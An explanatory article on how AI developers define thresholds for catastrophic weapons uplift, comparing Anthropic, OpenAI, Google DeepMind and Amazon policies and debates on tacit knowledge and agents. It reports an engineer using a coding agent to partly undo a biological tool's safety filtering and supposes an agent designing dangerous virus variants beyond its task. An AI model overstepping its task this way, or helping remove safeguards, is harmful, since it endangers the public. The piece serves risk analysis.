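# AI Agents and Weapons Development: How Developers Set Thresholds for Catastrophic Misuse

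## What weapons assistance from AI means, and how it is judged

Weapons assistance from AI is help that an artificial intelligence system gives a person in making, obtaining or using a weapon. The system may explain something, correct a mistake, write software, or carry out technical work itself. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies that name the kinds of assistance they consider potentially catastrophic and set out what they will do if a model becomes able to provide it.

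### The weapons at issue

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons cause harm through poisoning, infection, radiation or nuclear explosion. Conventional weapons include firearms, ordinary explosives and missiles. Cyber weapons are software and techniques for breaking into computer systems to disable them, steal from them or damage what they control.

Some weapons stand apart because a single use could kill so many people. An infectious agent can keep spreading long after its release, and a nuclear explosion can destroy a city centre. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists four features that mark a risk for special treatment: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools offer, the harm would be severe and large in scale, a credible path leads from the model to the harm, and the harm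 could be immediate or irreversible. Developers share no single numerical threshold for "catastrophic", but the Forum points to the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which sets it at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage.

Every member's policy covers at least two of three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Conventional weapons are not on the list, probably because most can't cause harm on a large enough scale and people who want them can get them elsewhere. Coverage also varies within CBRN. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares twelve companies' policies. It lists OpenAI and Meta as covering only biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind as also covering radiological and nuclear weapons.

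### From intention to use

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divided the path to a biological weapon into five stages. The same stages, given plainer names here, apply to other weapons. The first is planning, which means choosing an aim and a method, and the second is obtaining materials and the equipment to work them. The third is production, which means making enough of the harmful agent or device. The fourth is preparation for use, which puts it into a form that works outside the workshop, and the fifth is delivery to the target. An attempt fails if any stage fails, so even very good help with a single stage may not change the outcome.

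Some barriers along this path are informational, meaning that a person does not know which steps to take, or in what order, but could learn this from text. These barriers matter most at the planning stage, though every stage requires some knowledge that can be written down. Others are physical, because a person also needs materials, machines, premises and money, some of which governments and suppliers control. For a nuclear weapon, the greatest obstacle is obtaining fissile material, which is guarded. A third barrier is the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to write down, such as noticing that an experiment has begun to go wrong and knowing what to change. Tacit knowledge matters most in production and in preparation for use.

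Language models most directly affect the informational barriers. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, attributes this effect to models' ability to combine scattered public information and tailor it to a particular purpose. Whether models also lower the tacit barrier is more disputed. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that they do, by making parts of an expert's judgement cheap and available on demand. SecureBio supports this claim with an index of benchmark scores, but benchmarks measure a model's answers, not what a person can then do with them in a laboratory. The international review was more guarded and found substantial uncertainty about how much real-world risk has risen, given the practical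 barriers to producing such weapons, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

An AI model can do little to help someone overcome physical barriers to building a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on developers' policies from a foreign-policy research institute, acknowledges that tight enough control of key materials and technologies could make chemical or biological weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

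### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with the AI compared with what they could achieve without it. The baseline is whatever the person has without the AI, such as a search engine, textbooks and perhaps older AI tools. OpenAI made this comparison a design principle of its 2024 study. The internet already holds a lot of information about biological threats, so a model's ability to repeat some of it is little evidence of uplift.

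A user might ask a chatbot which isotope of uranium sustains a chain reaction in a power station, and the chatbot might correctly answer uranium-235. This exchange is harmless, though it may sound alarming. The chatbot provides no uplift, because a person without it could find the same fact in a school physics book.

Suppose 200 people who have never baked try to make croissants. Half use cookbooks and the internet, and the other half also use an AI model. If 40 in each group succeed, the model gave no uplift, even if all its advice was right. If 70 succeed with the model and 40 without it, the uplift is 30 percentage points. Much of that gain would probably come when a recipe is no longer enough and a beginner shows the model a photograph of flat dough and learns what went wrong.

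The answer depends heavily on the baseline, and developers have not settled on one. OpenAI's policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's policy used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk. Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with what is available now. The Frontier Model Forum describes problems with both approaches. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it does not reflect changes in the world that are unrelated to the model, and it may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model raises a beginner's chance of success by one percentage point over the last, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases raise the chance by ten points.

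Assistance is also judged by whose abilities it raises. Novice uplift lets people with little training do what specialists already know how to do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its models to provide novice uplift soon unless it added safeguards. Expert uplift lets trained teams do something new or more harmful. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) makes the same distinction between risk from diffusion and risk from amplification, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* makes it between lower barriers to entry and a higher ceiling of harm.

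A model could help novices without helping experts, or the reverse, and each kind of uplift calls for its own evidence. Few people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still of those would want to, so a model that gave novices the help of an expert adviser could greatly enlarge the group. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a novice with a college education, no deep relevant experience, and perhaps six months and $50,000, whose chance of success the model would raise to above 10 percent. Uplift to experts would leave the group small but increase the harm it could do. That is hard to test because the baseline is already a competent team and nobody has an answer key for a threat that does not yet exist.

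### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot answers questions and leaves the work to the person, while an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, web search, scientific software or laboratory equipment. Language models were essentially chat interfaces when Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy in September 2023. By the time it announced the third version, they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and take many steps on their own (Anthropic, 2026).

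When an AI agent carries out a task, the uplift it provides includes its own work as well as its advice. For example, a biologist who has never written a program may need to compare several thousand gene sequences. A chatbot can name suitable software and explain the commands, but the biologist still has to install the software, prepare the data and make sense of the error messages. An agent can do all of that and return the result without the biologist learning how to do any of it.

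Question-and-answer tests miss this part. In OpenAI's 2024 study, participants used GPT-4 without browsing or data-analysis tools, and the company acknowledged that such tools could have made the model considerably more useful. The person still has to do the hands-on work unless the agent can direct automated equipment.

### The if-then idea

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published that September when METR was called ARC Evals, set out the general design that most developers' policies have followed. It proposed that a developer state in advance how capable a model it can handle with its present protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or building more capable models until those protections improved. Anthropic adopted the first such policy the same month, OpenAI followed before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. The Carnegie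 Endowment primer calls such promises "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary.

In METR's own example, a model could walk a would-be terrorist through biological laboratory work in detail. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get that help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. The developer would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally, if it could not prevent misuse, and from building further models of that kind until it could protect the weights.

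These commitments were attractive partly because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects none for decades can both sign them. They require little more than testing until a test gives cause for alarm. METR still expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds and how they assess them.

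A developer first works out a threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI model, what harm they might do, and how. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it considers stronger safeguards necessary. It then uses tests to estimate how close a given model is to the threshold, and someone decides from the results which safeguards apply.

Turning a threshold into a test is the weakest step. Nobody can run the decisive test, which would ask determined novices to make and release a weapon with a model's help and compare them with a group that has no model. Developers instead use substitutes, ranging from laboratory tasks with harmless materials to written questions. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that the cheaper substitutes set the model a strictly easier task than the one of concern, so a poor score is a reason to think the model is below the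 threshold. This holds only if the testers got the best out of the model, since better prompting or extra tools might reveal more ability. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached the threshold, because a model can pass an easy test and still be of little use to a novice whose experiment is failing.

By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". A rule-out is evidence strong enough to show that a model is below a threshold. When a rule-out fails, a developer may make a precautionary determination, which means treating the model as over the threshold without proof that it crossed. Anthropic did this, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak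 case for persuading other companies or governments to act.

A developer can still release a model that has crossed a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most policies include a second check of whether the model is acceptable to deploy or train further once safeguards are in place. That depends on what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how well prepared society is.

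### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe harm in the world may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might cap how much a model increases the probability that a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon.

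A model's capability is only a proxy for the risk of catastrophic misuse, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. A model could stay above the same capability threshold for two years and pose less risk in the second if suppliers had begun to check their customers more strictly. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies setting thresholds in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and paid too little attention to how likely disaster was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

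Risk thresholds are better in principle, but they require risk estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence. AI developers have no record of AI-assisted attacks comparable to aviation engineers' long records of component failures, and a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, trace the routes from model to harm, and find the capability at which risk would pass the limit. Developers would then rely mainly on that capability threshold for day-to-day decisions. Risk estimates would help set the threshold but would not fully determine it.

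*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that thresholds should be precise enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that capability thresholds do not yet meet that standard either. Even so, according to METR, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and lets them add risk estimates.

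## How AI agents could help someone develop a weapon

The most detailed public threat models for AI agents concern biology. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its brief on agents and biological tools. Biological tools are specialised software or AI models that analyse or design biological molecules or sequences. The best known is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Forum consulted experts inside and outside its member companies and grouped the dangers they described into two types. Agents may lower the barriers for untrained people, and they may increase the maximum harm a skilled team can cause.

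### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

Many biological tools are openly available but hard to use. A user has to know which tool suits the problem, prepare the data in the right format, type commands into a terminal, write small programs to connect tools, and recognise whether the output makes sense. That takes training in both biology and computing. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and could make little of the codes and scores that came back. An agent that handled all this would open existing tools to people who could not use them before, even if it did not advance biology.

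For a skilled team that can already use the tools, an agent might instead search a much larger set of designs, find patterns that people would miss, and reduce the trial and error needed to improve a design. The Forum is describing governments and sophisticated groups here, and it warns that agents might also make these actors' work harder to detect or trace.

Biosecurity researchers used to expect language models to help novices by explaining biology, and biological tools to help experts by producing new designs. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) argues that agents have blurred this division. An agent that can run a biological tool lets novices use it and lets experts generate and test far more designs. A developer therefore can't judge the agent and the tool separately, because the danger may come from using them together.

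The tools have also improved quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies judged that current or near-term AI tools could design individual molecules, including toxins, according to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) notes that by August 2026 a Stanford team had reported using generative AI to design a virus not found in nature. However, the Forum's brief lists possibilities without estimating how likely they are.

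### What an agent adds to a chatbot

AI agents can choose and run biological tools, though so far unevenly. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents were good at naming a tool for a stated function but operated tools with mixed reliability.

An agent can also link tools so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. For example, a chemist who wants a washing powder enzyme that works in cold water might use one tool to predict the enzyme's shape, another to suggest changes and a third to estimate which changes would leave it stable. Someone still has to convert the files, discard unusable results and decide what to try next. Righetti and colleagues cite research in which agents built such a chain themselves and used it to design working nanobodies, which are small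 antibody fragments. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send their biological questions to agents, which will run the tools they need and explain the results in ordinary language.

When a command fails, an agent can read the error message, change the command and run it again, repeatedly. A chatbot's user has to notice the failure, copy the message back and try the next suggestion, and a novice may not realise that anything went wrong. Agents do this best in software, where failures appear quickly and usually produce a message. A failed experiment may not be apparent for days and may leave no clue to the cause. The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* similarly describes agents as increasingly good at long-term planning and at working through software or robots, but still poor at interpreting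 ambiguous physical feedback and at open-ended troubleshooting. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that agents matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical steps but did not automate the whole process.

A weapons project also involves logistics such as scheduling, tracking tasks and changing plans when something goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum thinks agents could reduce this burden even where the science stays as hard. An agent uses the same skills to organise a bakery's deliveries, so a developer could hardly remove them without ruining the product. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations focus on.

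Measuring what agents add is difficult. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, also from RAND, warn that choices about how to define, design, run, score and document a test materially affect what its results imply about risk. For instance, an agent given installed software and clean data may succeed at a task it would fail if it had to find both itself. Both results could be correct, but they would support different conclusions about what a novice could do with the agent.

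### When agents change the tools themselves

An agent could affect the risk by running an existing tool. Righetti and colleagues describe two other ways it could do so, by helping people remove a tool's safeguards and by helping them build new tools for harmful purposes.

Some developers of biological AI tools leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the tool performs poorly on hazardous tasks. This safeguard works best when restoring the ability takes rare skill. In a case study by Righetti and two colleagues, one of them, an AI engineer with no biology experience, took a weekend with a coding agent to reproduce earlier work that had partly undone such a safeguard.

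The case study is weaker evidence of what a true beginner could do, since the engineer knew AI well and could use published code that the earlier researchers had lacked. It had no comparison group, and the improvement on data that the tool had not trained on was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues judged the immediate danger low because better tools were already public, but they worry that any safeguard that relies on programming being difficult may not last long.

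Building a new tool may depend less on programming than on data. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open tool that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months, so a small team can do the engineering. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein structures it learned from, however, took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion.

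An agent that writes code ten times faster makes little difference if a harmful ability requires data that nobody has collected, but progress could be fast if the data already exist or someone publishes them. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they expect this to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict.

### The work that stays physical

A weapon designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks argues that turning an AI-designed virus into a real one still requires a skilled person to do the laboratory work. Growing living things also takes time, and the blogger eurydicelives, in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, doubts that AI will speed up cell division in the next ten years.

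Someone who has made the biological material must still turn it into a weapon. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, criticises most assessments for stopping at the design stage. The pathogen has to survive processing, larger-scale production and preparation for use, and each stage requires different skills and exposes it to contamination. Both the American and the Soviet weapons programmes at times had contamination problems they could not overcome.

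Some biologists doubt that AI adds much even to design. War on the Rocks associates Claus Wilke and David Bellamy with the view that designing a virus is so hard that AI will not surpass the best people, and that producing one would take more expertise than malicious groups, or even states, could assemble. Belshaw, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, quotes Wilke as saying that he has designed viruses computationally and develops and evaluates AI systems for protein design.

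The bioengineer in War on the Rocks thinks this goes too far and gives figures from an ordinary problem in drug research, designing a protein that sticks to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. Someone who needs one working protein might once have had to make and test a thousand candidates, but now might need only two or three. Better software has not removed the laboratory work, but it has greatly reduced it, so better information can lower a physical barrier.

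Whole viruses are harder to design. Only about 5 percent of the Stanford team's designs were viable, and those were at least 92 percent identical to an existing virus. The bioengineer expects the success rate to rise, but finds that resemblance somewhat reassuring because it suggests that defences against known viruses will still be the most useful.

### Whether tacit knowledge still protects

The sceptics' best evidence comes from people who had far more help than any chatbot user. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon at one institute and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce the weapon. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the design institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions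 then took three more years of testing.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that tacit knowledge includes more than laboratory tips. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some is part of how an organisation arranges its work. Covert groups have trouble building any of it because secrecy hinders learning. A novice also can't tell when an AI model's instructions are wrong, and even correct instructions don't give anyone the skill to carry them out.

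Olvera makes the same argument about laboratory work in *Tacit Knowledge*. People learn practical biology much as they learn plumbing or surgery, by watching others and then failing many times under supervision. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists, once sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. It had made mistakes at several steps, which Olvera attributes to inexperience with those steps.

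Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND reject the whole presumption. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises their 2025 paper as arguing that what people call tacit knowledge breaks down into separate abilities, and that AI models may be able to explain each of them in words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist, who had no scientific training and learned to build a bomb largely from online sources, solving unexpected problems as he went. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

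Breivik's example shows that a determined amateur can learn hard practical work from text. But he did it without AI, and he was making explosives, not growing living cultures, which can die or become contaminated. We also can't tell from one success how many other people tried and failed.

Götting's reply is more specific to AI. He told Transformer that his team was shocked when an OpenAI model outscored most expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. He suggested that people may call this knowledge tacit because nobody can keep so many scattered details in mind without years of experience, whereas a language model can. A reader who had worked with DNA objected in a comment under Olvera's essay that introductory university courses teach much of what it presents as rare skill, and that Aum Shinrikyo was freakishly incompetent. This is only one anonymous comment, but it is a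 fair reason not to conclude too much from a single failed group.

Part of this dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" means. A model may supply many of the details that experts seldom write down if the user asks for them, but text can't pass on manual skill or a team's shared way of working. The Soviet case involved both kinds of knowledge. An AI model is more like the visiting scientists than the factory's written instructions, because it can answer questions. Unlike the scientists, though, it has only the information the user provides, and a beginner may not know what to provide. It would be harder to guide someone through the three years of adapting the process to the site.

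Laboratory evidence so far supports the sceptics, at least for novices. Transformer reports a trial with 153 novices in which models from mid-2025 brought no significant improvement on the core tasks, though those models are now more than a year old. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports that people who work in laboratories and government see the threat as less imminent than public debate suggests. It attributes this gap partly to advocacy groups, which have a reason to dwell on worst cases.

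The need for tacit knowledge does not stop someone who already has it. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and a disgruntled virologist with an agent is a more plausible danger than an untrained person with one. A lack of motive has probably held such experts back. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, nobody can say with confidence how much a lack of knowledge has helped prevent attacks.

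### Laboratories that take written instructions

Automation could weaken the skill barrier by doing physical work that a person lacks the skill to do. Cloud laboratories run experiments for remote customers, partly with robots, and an agent could write the instructions and read the results. If a machine handles the liquids, the customer needs to know what to ask for but doesn't need the manual skill. The barrier then becomes largely one of information, which AI models are good at supplying.

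Automation has reduced the need for tacit laboratory knowledge only in places. Olvera says that today's automated laboratories are mostly purpose-built, and experts have to recalibrate them for each new workflow. Much of the tacit knowledge is still needed, but now by the people who set up the machines. Transformer reports that many bioengineering tasks have too many steps to automate fully, and a bioengineer in War on the Rocks expects automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose robots could eventually make laboratory expertise transferable.

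Materials and access to the machines would still be physical barriers. A commercial laboratory can ask who its customers are, keep records and refuse an order, whereas someone with the skills to do the work themselves would not face these checks. For this reason, Righetti and colleagues want governments to invest in checks where digital plans become physical products, including oversight of cloud laboratories and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Automation would therefore replace a natural barrier, the need for hands-on skill, with checks that someone has to maintain. Olvera expects proper regulation of automated laboratories but notes that the rules are not yet in place.

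A group that owns its automated equipment would not face a supplier's checks in the same way. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* therefore argues that agents lower barriers more for some actors than for others, and that the near-term concern should be actors who can pair an agent with a laboratory built for it, especially well-funded groups outside government. Such a group might have plenty of money but few scientists, so it does not fit neatly into the novice or expert categories that developers use.

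### Dangerous work without a malicious request

Even if nobody wants a weapon, an agent might end up doing dangerous work while pursuing a goal that everyone involved considers legitimate. A research team could ask an agent for a vaccine that will still work in five years. The agent might try to predict how the virus could change to evade the vaccine, then decide to design such variants to test the vaccine against them. It could do this without being asked for a more dangerous virus or wanting to harm anyone. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* traces this kind of risk to broad research goals, access to outside tools and weak supervision.

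To detect a malicious user, a developer can look for a suspicious request or a false identity, although a careful person will hide both. When the goal is permitted, the warning signs appear only in what the agent does. The Frontier Model Forum observes that these signs may be spread over tool use, code and data access, and that current risk assessments often focus on how people interact with AI models. It expects future agents to carry out parts of biological workflows with little human involvement, which would make harmful activity harder to notice or interrupt.

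Public evidence of malicious use is limited and ambiguous. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the company saw these cases as signs of significant dual-use research linked to states of concern, not as evidence that an attack with its models' help was imminent. It also acknowledged that intent is difficult to establish.

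There is no public evidence that an AI agent has begun dangerous biological work by itself. Homeland Security Newswire reports that no agent is known to have independently started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen, or released one. This is reassuring about the present, but few agents have yet had the laboratory access that such work would require. eurydicelives doubts that the danger will grow much even if more agents gain that access, because a hostile AI system would find digital weapons easier to use than biological ones. That argument does not apply to a system that drifts into hazardous research because its assigned task is biological.

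Bettelheim and Owens report that some experts would avoid the problem by building AI tools that, like AlphaFold, serve specific research purposes and cannot start tasks on their own. But if a general-purpose agent can download and run such a tool, the two together form an autonomous system.

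## The thresholds developers have set for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Developers have turned these concerns about novices, skilled teams and agents into threshold definitions of a sentence or two each. The definitions generally cover who receives help, which weapons it is for, how much it adds to a given baseline, and how much harm could follow. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for helping novices with known weapons and an upper one that mainly concerns novel weapons. Google DeepMind has one critical threshold and, since April 2026, a lower one.

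Developers often change the wording of their thresholds, and small changes can matter. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one of them changed what a model would have to do to cross the upper threshold.

### Anthropic's current thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Its lower threshold covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1 in its system cards, the reports on safety tests and decisions that it publishes with each model. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The definition gives no baseline for comparison.

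A model reaches the upper threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team do everything from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do if the best AI models were those of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

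CB-2 requires much more than useful advice. By analogy, a well-funded car company might have good young engineers who have never designed a racing engine. A model that explained combustion to them would help, but the company would still have to hire a veteran designer. To meet a standard like CB-2, the model would have to make that designer unnecessary.

### From AI Safety Levels to CB-1 and CB-2

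Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, used numbered AI Safety Levels to describe both models and the safeguards they needed. The company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about what such models could do. From October 2024, the levels described only the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them.

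By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained two thresholds for CBRN weapons, numbered to match the safety levels they required. CBRN-3 concerned the same novices as CB-1 does now, but it covered all four kinds of weapon and set no minimum scale of harm. Anthropic argued that a model that reached this threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as well.

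CBRN-4, which Anthropic had added that March, concerned "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. A model could reach this threshold by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, or dramatically lowering technical barriers.

The February version (3.0) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced both thresholds. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and limited the lower threshold, now called CB-1, to weapons with catastrophic potential. Read literally, CBRN-3 would have covered a model that helped a science graduate make a chemical weapon that could kill a dozen people, but CB-1 probably would not. For the upper threshold, Anthropic replaced state programmes with a broader category of "threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support.

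Anthropic also stopped tying future thresholds to numbered safety levels. It had found that a fixed list of controls was too rigid for models that did not yet exist, and preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about risk. It still uses the levels to describe the protections on its existing models.

### The May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold

The new upper threshold lasted three months. Under the February text, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" a capable group make and deploy weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The difficulty was that a model might have to do very little to give significant help.

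*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the problem in April, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The company wrote that the wording of its policy, taken at face value, applied to Opus 4.7 and to "many models already". It said this very literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about, and that it expected to revise the text.

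Version 3.3 raised the amount of help a model must provide to cross the threshold. A model that saved an expert team three months of reading might have crossed the February threshold, but it would not cross the May one if the team still needed its specialist. Anthropic also specified a richer team and added the 2023 baseline.

At the same time, the May revision lowered the amount of harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the May threshold but not the February one. Lowering the harm required made the policy stricter, but the change to the help required, which loosened it, probably matters more for current models.

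Anthropic said the new text would better match the threat it had in mind. It later described the change as a clarification and not a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' published terms. That description is reasonable for how Anthropic had been applying the threshold, since it had already judged that Opus 4.7 did not cross it. But the wording did change in substance, because the same model could cross the threshold under one text and not under the other.

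Outsiders have reason to be uneasy when a company rewrites a threshold soon after conceding that its models literally meet it. But Anthropic disclosed the problem a month before it changed the text, and the new definition is much more specific. The revision did not change CB-1, even though Anthropic had written in the same system card that it was also hard to be confident whether a model passed that threshold. The July version did not change the wording of CB-1 or CB-2.

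### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, treated all CBRN threats as one category and graded them low, medium, high or critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only the high and critical grades and has thresholds only for biological and chemical capabilities. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics that have no thresholds.

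Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This uplift is measured against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The definition of High sets no separate minimum level of harm, but the framework as a whole concerns severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

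A model can reach Critical either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or by completing the full cycle of engineering or synthesis without human intervention. An agent that did all the computer work but left the laboratory work to a person would not complete the full cycle, but it could still reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop such a threat. Neither Anthropic nor Google has a CBRN threshold that depends on a model working without people.

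These definitions may soon change. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations. Three months later, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The immediate cause was a model's cyber capabilities, not biology. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes later changes in how the company contains, monitors and reviews its models, including new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

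### Google DeepMind's expected harm

Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need.

Google's threshold for CBRN weapons is CBRN uplift level 1. A model reaches this level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google judges this using reference scenarios, specific threats it has worked out in advance, but the framework's section on CBRN weapons does not describe them. The baseline is a world without generative AI, which produces new text, images or designs.

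Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, it would add 20 expected deaths a year, although an attack would remain very unlikely. The increase also depends on factors outside the model. If twice as many people wanted to carry out such an attack, the same model would add roughly twice the expected harm.

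OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model enables a novice to do and does not require an estimate of how many novices would try. Anterola and colleagues point out a similar difference between the two companies' cyber thresholds, and conclude that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's. The same could happen with biological weapons if a model made novices much more capable but Google judged that very few would attempt an attack.

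Version 3.1 also introduced a lower "tracked capability level", which a model reaches if its uplift creates a material risk of CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google can therefore respond to the risk of smaller attacks without declaring that a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Google also sets an alert threshold for the critical level, which should warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

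### Meta, xAI and Amazon

Other developers have set their thresholds differently. Amazon's 2025 framework set a single threshold for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. A model would reach it by giving interactive, expert-level instruction that went beyond other public research or tools and enabled a non-specialist to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

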